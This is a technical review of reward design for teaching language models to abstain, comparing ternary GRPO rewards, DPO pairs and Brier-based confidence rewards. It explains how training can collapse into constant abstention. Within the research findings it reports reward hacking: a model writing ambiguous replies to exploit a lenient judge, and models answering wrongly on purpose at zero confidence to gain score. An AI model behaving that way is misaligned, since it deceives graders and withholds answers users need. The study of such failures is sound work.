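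A clean test would train the same starting model on three versions of the preference data, each with the same partly known questions and the same number of pairs. The first version would only rank correct answers over wrong ones, the second would also rank abstentions over wrong answers, and the third would rank correct answers over abstentions and abstentions over wrong answers, with every sampled answer included. Results should be reported separately for each success rate, from 0/10 to 10/10. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the first version should leave its willingness to answer roughly unchanged, the second should make it abstain at every success rate, and only the third should make it answer more as its success rate rises.

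## Reinforcement learning with a middle reward for abstention

Fixed preference pairs show how often a model gets a question right only if the trainer includes every sampled answer. GRPO provides this information during training, because it samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response against the others. To rank abstention between correct and wrong answers, a trainer can use a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

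### A group of eight

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards add up to −4, so their mean is −0.5, and their standard deviation is 0.71. An abstention's reward of 0 is 0.5 above the mean, which gives it an advantage of about +0.71. Now reverse the counts, so that five answers are correct and one is wrong:

| Group | Mean reward | Advantage: correct | Abstention | Wrong |
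|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Abstention becomes more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{n_w - n_c}{G \cdot \mathrm{std}}$$

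Abstention therefore gains whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This applies a 50% answering threshold without anyone labelling the question as known or unknown.

In the first group, the correct answer has the largest advantage, so training favours it when the model attempts the question. But the model also becomes less likely to attempt the question. Advantages within a group add up to zero, and the two abstentions have a total advantage of 1.41, so the six answers have a total of −1.41.

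A binary reward, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, would give the abstentions in the first group an advantage of −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. If the group had no correct answer, all eight advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

### The ternary reward in practice

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards. They trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with up to 50 web pages supplied for each, and had Llama 3.3-70B judge the answers. These are the CRAG results for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with the web pages in the prompt:

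| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, unknown questions relabelled "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward halved errors and lowered correct answers by 3.7 points. About five in six of the extra abstentions replaced a wrong answer, so abstaining more is worthwhile even if an error is only a fifth as bad as a correct answer is good. Training with either reward produced more correct answers than the untrained model gave, presumably because it improved the model's use of the web pages. Without the pages, the ternary reward lowered Llama's correct answers on CRAG from 40.1% to 38.7% and its errors from 44.5% to 16.3%.

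The policy partly transferred to other question sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Llama without retrieval got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong after ternary training. It was right on only a third of the questions it attempted, well below the reward's 50% threshold, so it would have scored better by always abstaining.

On CRAG questions that require comparing two named things, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while correct answers rose by 19 points and abstentions by only 4. Wei and colleagues present this as robustness to questions that invite guessing, but they don't report the binary reward's result on these questions. Most of the gain may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the reward for abstaining.

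The gains were also smaller for models that started out better. The score (correct answers minus wrong ones) rose by 32 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 11 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 9 for Llama 3.3-70B, all of which are weak by current standards.

### Choosing the middle value

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstention. They conclude that 0 gives the best balance, because it produced the highest score. But their score gives abstentions zero points, so it favours the model trained with that value. The last column of the table rescores the same models with half a point for each abstention:

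| Reward for abstaining in training | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, abstention worth 0 | Score, abstention worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Training with a reward of 0.5 for abstention gives a higher score when an abstention earns more than about 0.26 on the test. The results therefore give stronger support to the idea that the trainer can control caution through the reward than to the idea that the reward should be 0.

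A more elaborate reward did worse. For questions that the starting model never got right in 256 tries, abstention earned 1 and every other response earned −1. Other questions kept the ternary reward. The score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, and errors rose to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the model improved during training.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports that explanation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The higher reward matters only when the model correctly answers a question labelled unknown, and then it penalizes that answer. Adding the same labels to the binary reward did reduce errors, from 39.5% to 30.6%, because binary training otherwise gives the model no incentive to abstain.

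### Transfer to mathematics

Wei and colleagues tested the CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The ternary model got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong, a little better than the untrained model's 83.0% and 16.3%. The supervised model trained to abstain on unknown questions got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%.

This looks like extreme over-refusal, but the supervised model may also have lost the ability to solve the problems. A model trained with supervision on CRAG answers without any abstentions got only 16.3% of GSM8K right and 83.7% wrong. Both supervised models were trained to imitate short reference answers, which probably damaged their step-by-step reasoning. A third supervised model, trained to imitate its own reasoning and abstentions, still got 79.5% right. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against training on bare answers than against supervised abstention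 training in general.

### Fixed pairs, refreshed pairs and online training

An appendix to *TruthRL* compares GRPO with DPO on fixed pairs and with iterative DPO, which samples new responses and builds new pairs after each round of training. All the models started from Llama 3.1-8B and had retrieved text:

| Training | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | Average of four test sets: correct | Average: wrong |
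|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.8% | 40.9% | 44.3% | 48.7% |
| Round 2 | 56.1% | 39.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Round 3 | 57.5% | 29.5% | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| Round 4 | 52.9% | 33.9% | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Refreshing the pairs helped for three rounds and then made the model worse. After the third round, the model matched the GRPO-trained model on correct answers but still made far more errors. Wei and colleagues conclude that online training, which scores the model's current responses throughout, works better than training on fixed or periodically refreshed data.

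The methods also differed in when they favoured abstention. As in Xu and colleagues' design, the DPO pairs favoured "I don't know" only when all the sampled answers were wrong, whereas the GRPO reward favoured it whenever fewer than half the attempts were correct. Building the DPO pairs for a 50% threshold would make the comparison fairer and might narrow the gap.

### The grader's part in the result

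*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest system that answers questions about photographs, many of them taken with cameras mounted on glasses. Because the contest deducted points for wrong answers, the team trained its model to say "I don't know" through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team came second in two tasks and first in the third. Those placings also reflect its search system and its method of combining several answers, so they don't show how much each kind of abstention training contributed.

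The team had no access to the contest's grader, so it built a substitute with GPT-4o-mini, using the prompt whose scores best matched the official ones. Both the substitute and the official grader marked many acceptable answers wrong. Under a ternary reward, this strictness encourages abstention because more answers in each group are marked wrong.

Wei and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they replaced their AI judge with a program that applied fixed rules. The model stopped giving correct answers and abstained on about 96% of questions. A likely cause is that the program rejected correct answers whose wording differed from the reference.

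A model can learn to exploit a lenient judge. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that when a single AI judge sorts responses into correct, wrong and abstained, the model learns to write ambiguous responses. The judge may count these as correct if they contain the right answer and as abstentions otherwise, so the model escapes the penalty for errors. To prevent this, they first searched the responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the rest to the judge.

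### How training can end in constant abstention

Gao and colleagues used the same ternary reward to train Llama 3.1-8B on Natural Questions without retrieval. Abstentions rose quickly at the start of training and correct answers fell. With a batch of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. Every response in a group then received a reward of 0, so every advantage was zero and the model could not learn any further.

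They explain this by what each group contains. A group can affect the rate of abstention only if it includes both abstentions and answers. Among such groups, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common at the start of training. Abstentions always have a positive advantage in these groups, and their exact reward makes no difference. With four wrong answers at −1 and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1 whether its reward is −0.9, 0 or 1.

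Abstaining is the right response to a question the model always gets wrong. Training on such questions is a problem when it also makes the model abstain on questions it could answer. Group composition alone doesn't explain why this happens or why the model fails to recover.

### Why the reference model doesn't pull it back

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse both questions mathematically. They treat each response as a choice between answering and abstaining, followed by the content. The model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ measures its inclination to answer and $v_0$ is the reference model's value. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's answers are right with probability $p$, answering earns $m = p - (1-p)L$ on average. Training then changes $v$ in proportion to

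$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

The $m$ term comes from the reward, and the $\beta$ term pulls the model back towards the reference model. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which is 0.25 if the model answers half the time, about 0.01 if it answers 1% of the time, and almost zero if it has stopped answering.

The collapse proceeds as follows:

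1. The model starts by answering nearly everything, and its errors cost more than its correct answers earn.
2. Training lowers its inclination to answer. Because the same internal signal governs the decision for all questions, it also answers fewer of those it knows.
3. As answers become rare, the model seldom samples the correct ones that would show it should answer, so the reward gradient shrinks.
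4. The pull towards the reference model shrinks by the same factor. The KL divergence averages over the responses that the current model gives, so it barely registers those the model has stopped giving.
5. The average reward rises towards zero, roughly as $-1/t$ after training time $t$. Someone watching the reward curve sees steady improvement while coverage disappears.

The KL penalty is also too small to discourage constant abstention. If the reference model answers 95% of the time, abstaining on everything gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value in both TruthRL and KARL, the penalty is 0.003 points. If the reference model loses 0.2 points per question on average, constant abstention is better for any $\beta$ below about 0.067. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, over the reference model's responses, would prevent this, because the penalty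 would grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approached zero.

The proof requires that answering every question loses points on average, that the model can choose to abstain during training, and that the questions share an internal signal with a limited range. If each question had its own independent setting, training would approach the correct threshold rule. In theory, the model can escape from constant abstention, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the shared signal must move. An ordinary language model is more complicated than the models covered by the proof, so the evidence for real systems has to come from experiments.

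### How normalisation can turn any penalty into 1

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a separate problem once answers are rare. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or +2.65, if it is correct. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time.

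A penalty of $L = 4.5$ is meant to make the model answer only when its chance of being correct is at least 82%. GRPO's normalisation shifts this threshold towards 50% when the model answers a question less than about once per group. When answers are more common, training still discourages answering questions with success rates below 82%. For questions with success rates between 50% and 82%, the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so how often the model answers depends on the group size instead of the penalty. With $L = 1$, the intended threshold is already 50%, and normalisation doesn't change it.

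Che and colleagues confirmed this using a four-parameter decision rule attached to a frozen model. When the rule produced fewer than one answer per group on average, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect on its tendency to answer. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevents the distortion but not the collapse. A common refinement of GRPO, which replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward with newly sampled ones, doesn't prevent the collapse either, because the discarded groups had no effect on training.

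### Live tests at two sizes

Che and colleagues then trained full models, without dividing by the standard deviation. They mixed questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B usually gets right with enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer them correctly, getting 94% to 97% right when forced to respond. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model abstain on the easy ones, and it supports Gao and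 colleagues' explanation. At the end of the collapsed run, the measured reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the reference model was negligible.

The 7-billion-parameter version answered only about half of the easy questions at the start. It also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900 to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. This single run shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens or what determines its timing.

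These tests use one model family, short questions and a mixture chosen to make the collapse possible. They also give abstention its own token at a fixed position. A model that can reason for a paragraph before writing "I don't know" might behave differently, but nobody has tested the theory on such responses.

Wei and colleagues used the same three-level order, but their models did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering probably earned points on average in that training data. The test results for Llama 3.1-8B fit this explanation, since before training it got 48.8% of CRAG questions right with retrieval and 43.5% wrong. Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval is harder to explain this way. It started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong but still attempted a third of the questions after training, and got most of those right. Collapse is therefore possible but not certain when answering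 loses points on average, at least in training runs of ordinary length.

### Rewards that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues set the reward for abstention according to whether any response in the group is correct. If so, abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If not, abstentions earn 1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, which stops groups without a correct answer from pushing the model towards abstention. In the second, every question uses the group-dependent reward.

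| Llama 3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| New reward, first stage all binary | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that the model must still abstain sometimes in the first stage. After purely binary training it never abstained, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The method also needs hard training questions. When the starting model already answered about 90% of the training questions correctly, it learned to abstain on only 0.5% of the test questions.

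Part of the improvement over the ternary reward comes from lowering the threshold for answering. In the group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the new reward discourages abstention even though most attempts fail. If a model is right 20% of the time, eight attempts include at least one correct answer 83% of the time. With a penalty of 1 per error, the new method beats the ternary reward in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set that Gao and colleagues report. With a penalty of 3, it does so in only two. The method therefore suits uses where preserving correct answers matters more than avoiding errors.

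*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward and adjusts the abstention's advantage after normalisation. It adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In the group with one correct and five wrong answers, this adds 0.67 and raises the abstention's advantage from +0.71 to +1.37. The method adjusts the advantage rather than the reward because changing the reward would alter the group's mean and standard deviation, cutting the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54.

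The ternary reward already favours abstention exactly when $\hat{p}$ is below one half. Pan and colleagues adjust it because, they say, a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but their adjustment strengthens the push towards abstention without moving that threshold. It also strengthens abstention in groups that contain no correct answer, the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse.

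Their results don't establish an improvement. On Llama 3.1-8B, the method had a better abstention score than the ternary reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets, but 31 coin tosses would produce 17 or more heads 36% of the time. The reported lead in five of six categories includes ties and uses the better of two models. Each result comes from one short run, and accuracy on one dataset was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at an adjustment strength of 0.3 and 56% at 0.5. This looks more like random variation between runs than an effect of the method.

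Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set a different reward for each question before training. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, searches Wikipedia over several turns and can finish with "not enough information". A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly with probability $p$, abstaining earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

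where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining earns 0.37 on a question with a 10% success rate and 0.07 on one with a 70% success rate. Answering pays better above a success rate of about 25%. A further correction lowers the abstention reward when the model abstains more than expected across a batch, and raises it when the model abstains less.

Fixed rewards for abstaining failed when the model had no prior training in search. A reward of just 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. In a group without a correct answer, rewards of 0.05 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so keeping the reward small offered little protection. The training also had no KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. With the adjustable reward and $\gamma = 0.2$, the model answered 45.9% of questions correctly and 29.5% incorrectly, compared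 with 49.3% and 49.0% when abstaining earned nothing.

The advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues first taught the model to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model. A fixed reward of 0.2 then gave 48.8% correct answers and 27.3% wrong ones, while the adjustable reward with $\gamma = 0.25$ gave 50.9% and 26.6%. This initial training therefore prevented most of the damage.

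The table below gives an abstention's advantage in the two groups of eight under each design. The values for Zhang and colleagues' design assume $\gamma = 0.2$, a prior success rate equal to the share of correct attempts in the group, and no batch correction.

| Reward | 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −0.38 | −1.29 |
| Ternary | +0.71 | −0.71 |
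| Gao and colleagues | −0.38 | −1.29 |
| Pan and colleagues | +1.37 | −1.37 |
| Zhang and colleagues | +0.31 | −1.27 |

Gao and colleagues' reward gives the same advantages as the binary reward in both groups, and gives different advantages only when no answer in a group is correct. Che and colleagues propose a more radical change. They would have the model always answer with a stated confidence, and apply the threshold only when people use the model.

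### Matching the reward to the model

The same abstention reward can have very different effects on two models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
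|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models handle a generous abstention reward better. But they tested two models from different companies, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, and accuracy explains the pattern well. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% right, so answering everything would have earned it −0.06 points per question. Its abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% once the reward for abstaining rose above that. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would have earned it 0.35 points per question, slightly more than even the highest abstention reward. The test had only about 100 questions,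 so differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but the gap between 41% and 100% is far too large for that.

This suggests a quick check before training, which is to compare the planned reward for abstaining with the model's average reward when it answers every question. If abstaining earns more reward, the run meets the main condition in Che and colleagues' analysis and may collapse. Adding easier questions, or raising the model's accuracy first as Gao and colleagues do, would reduce the risk without changing the threshold.

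Training can also fail because the model never abstains during training. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training. Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its correct answers to 66%, but it never abstained afterward. Jha and colleagues also tried first training the model to imitate "I don't know" responses on a random 30% of medical questions. After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems with a reward of −0.5, this model abstained on 39% of them, and errors fell to 26%. It got 35% of all the problems right, down from 46% before any training. About 57% of the answers it did give were correct, above the untrained model's 46% but below the 66% from reinforcement learning alone.

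## Effects on calibration

A model can decide correctly when to abstain and still misstate how likely it is to be right. Suppose it has a 60% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 95% chance on the other half, answers all of them, and always states 95% confidence. If the answering threshold is 50%, answering every question is the best policy because both chances exceed the threshold. But the model is right 77.5% of the time overall, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.95 − 0.775 = 0.175.

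The reverse can happen too. If the model stated 77.5% confidence on every question, its ECE would be zero. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the threshold for answering rises to 75%, so a model acting on that stated confidence would still answer everything and average 0.1 points per question. If it answered only the questions it gets right 95% of the time, it would average 0.4.

Abstention training with a fixed threshold does little to teach calibration. A ternary reward with a 50% threshold doesn't train the model to distinguish a 60% chance of being correct from a 95% chance, since answering maximizes expected reward in both cases.

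### Preference training and overconfidence

Researchers noticed overconfidence in preference-trained models before most work on abstention training. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, trace the finding to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. They asked two open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, before and after preference training. One model was trained with PPO and the other with DPO. Both models' ratings were spread out before training and bunched near the top afterwards.

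Reward models are a likely cause of overconfidence. Leng and colleagues made two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. A model trained with such a reward model gets a higher reward for stating high confidence, whether or not it is right.

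The effect on calibration error is less consistent. For Llama 3-8B, plain PPO lowered ECE in nine of 12 comparisons. On GSM8K with written reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. In that case, ECE fell because more answers were right, since stated confidence did not fall.

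Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains a point at full confidence and loses one at zero confidence. These adjustments are reversed for a response that scores one point below average.

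On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, the first repair cut Llama 3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.121 and the second cut it to 0.046, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. But neither repair improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on these questions. This ability is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.58 under plain PPO, 0.56 after the first repair and 0.58 after the second. The model had mostly lowered its confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which does little to help it abstain on the questions it would get wrong. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the repairs did raise AUROC, from 0.52 to 0.55 and 0.56 respectively.

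Newer models show a similar pattern in their token probabilities. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared supervised and preference-trained checkpoints from four open model series, including OLMo 3 and SmolLM3. On multiple-choice questions, preference training widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1), while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities, undid most of this widening. Calibration error then differed between the two training stages by at most 0.015.

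Preference training thus seems to have exaggerated these models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The formula for the minimum of the DPO loss suggests how. With $\beta = 0.1$, if two responses start out equally likely and one wins 60% of the comparisons between them, it ends up 58 times as likely as the other.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can harm calibration more. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy stayed at about 54% and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. AUROC was 0.50 in both cases because the trained model stated close to 100% confidence in every answer.

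### Calibration before and after abstention training

Most studies of abstention training don't show what happened to the model's confidence. Xu et al., Cheng et al., Sun et al. and Gao et al. mainly report the shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses, or scores computed from those shares.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration before and after training. One of its two changes to the ternary reward makes an answer's reward depend on the model's confidence $c$, measured as the average probability of the tokens it wrote. A correct answer earns $1 - 0.5(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-1 - 0.5c^2$, so a wrong answer scores $-1.41$ at 90% confidence and $-1.02$ at 20%.

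The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses in the group. For example, a group of eight might contain one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 94% chance that the model's true success rate on this question is below one half, and each abstention gets a reward of 0.44. With five correct answers and one wrong, each abstention gets −0.44.

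Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 31% on average. For Llama 3-8B on Natural Questions, it fell from 0.318 to 0.193. But ECE was measured only on the questions the model answered, and training changed which questions those were. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43% with prompting alone to 69%. That rise is about twice as large as the fall in ECE, so it could explain the whole improvement even if the model's confidence had not fallen.

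The comparison with an ordinary ternary reward covers answers and abstentions but not calibration. On Natural Questions, Llama trained with the new reward answered 26.5% of questions correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, compared with 33.7% and 19.4% under the ternary reward (calculated from the published precision and truthfulness). The new reward therefore lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided. It is still unknown whether an abstention reward on its own improves calibration, worsens it or has no effect.

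### A reward for honest confidence

A trainer who wants accurate confidence can reward it directly. Damani and colleagues had the model write an answer and then a confidence $c$, and scored both together:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

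The expected score is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, so honest reporting is optimal. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.24 if it states 95%. The expected score for honest reporting, $p^2$, also increases with $p$, so the model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

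This reward has a close connection to abstention. Suppose that at threshold $t$ a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, and that the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. Adding up its score over every threshold and doubling the total gives

$$2\int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad \text{if right}, \qquad 2\int_0^c (-t)\,dt = -c^2 \quad \text{if wrong}$$

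He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that these rewards are exactly equivalent to Damani and colleagues' rewards. A ternary reward trains the model at one threshold, while the Brier-based reward trains it at all thresholds.

Damani and colleagues trained on a version of HotpotQA with zero, one or both of the relevant passages removed, so that some questions lacked the evidence to answer them:

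| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

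The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. AUROC, which matters more for abstention, rose from 0.54 to 0.69. On unfamiliar datasets, ECE was still high at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to do so reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when told not to analyze its uncertainty.

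### Scoring rules that pay for wrong answers

A poor balance between the two terms can reward the model for giving wrong answers on purpose. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 when $p$ is 40%. It can get a higher score, 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets with different rewards. The figures are accuracy, on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems:

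| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | HotpotQA: hard | DeepMath: easy | DeepMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Log loss gives an answer with stated confidence $c$ a score of $\ln c$ if it is right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. This makes it optimal to report confidence honestly, but the penalty is unbounded and can outweigh the reward for being right. An honest answer therefore scores better than a deliberately wrong one only if its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

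With the Brier term doubled, the expected reward is $2p^2 - p$, which is positive only above 50%. This happens to be the threshold of a ternary reward. Some models trained with these rewards did start replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is effectively an abstention. On DeepMath, the model should still have answered the problems it gets right more than half the time, but accuracy fell to zero there as well. This resembles the collapse into constant abstention that Che and colleagues describe.

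A trainer can choose whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence, even among rewards that give no credit for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues ordered several such rewards by which of the two they penalise more, and the trained models' biases mostly followed that order. The reward at the cautious end gives $c$ for a correct answer at confidence $c$ and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It penalises confident errors heavily, and in one case it lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

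Another way to remove the incentive for deliberate errors is to train the confidence separately. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies reinforcement learning only to the confidence statement, after the model has written its answer. Because the answer is fixed by then, the model can't increase its reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues describe the reward as a bounded log loss. However, this method does not directly train the model to answer better.

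### Applying the cut-off only at use

Che and colleagues recommend a combined reward because it avoids the collapse. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence. It abstains only in deployment, when its reported confidence falls below a cut-off. Under a ternary reward, the training signal fades as the model answers less often. The gradient of the expected Brier term with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(p - c)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, so it is strongest when $c$ is furthest from $p$. If the model reports 0% confidence on a question it gets right 40% of the time, the gradient is 0.8.

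They also argue that the reward for correctness should weigh more than the Brier term. With equal weights, a right answer at 0% confidence scores $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as a wrong one, so a model stuck at 0% confidence gets no extra reward for being right. Equal weights still worked well for Damani and colleagues, presumably because their model never came close to that state. Raising the weight is a precaution with little downside, and Che and colleagues used a weight of 2.

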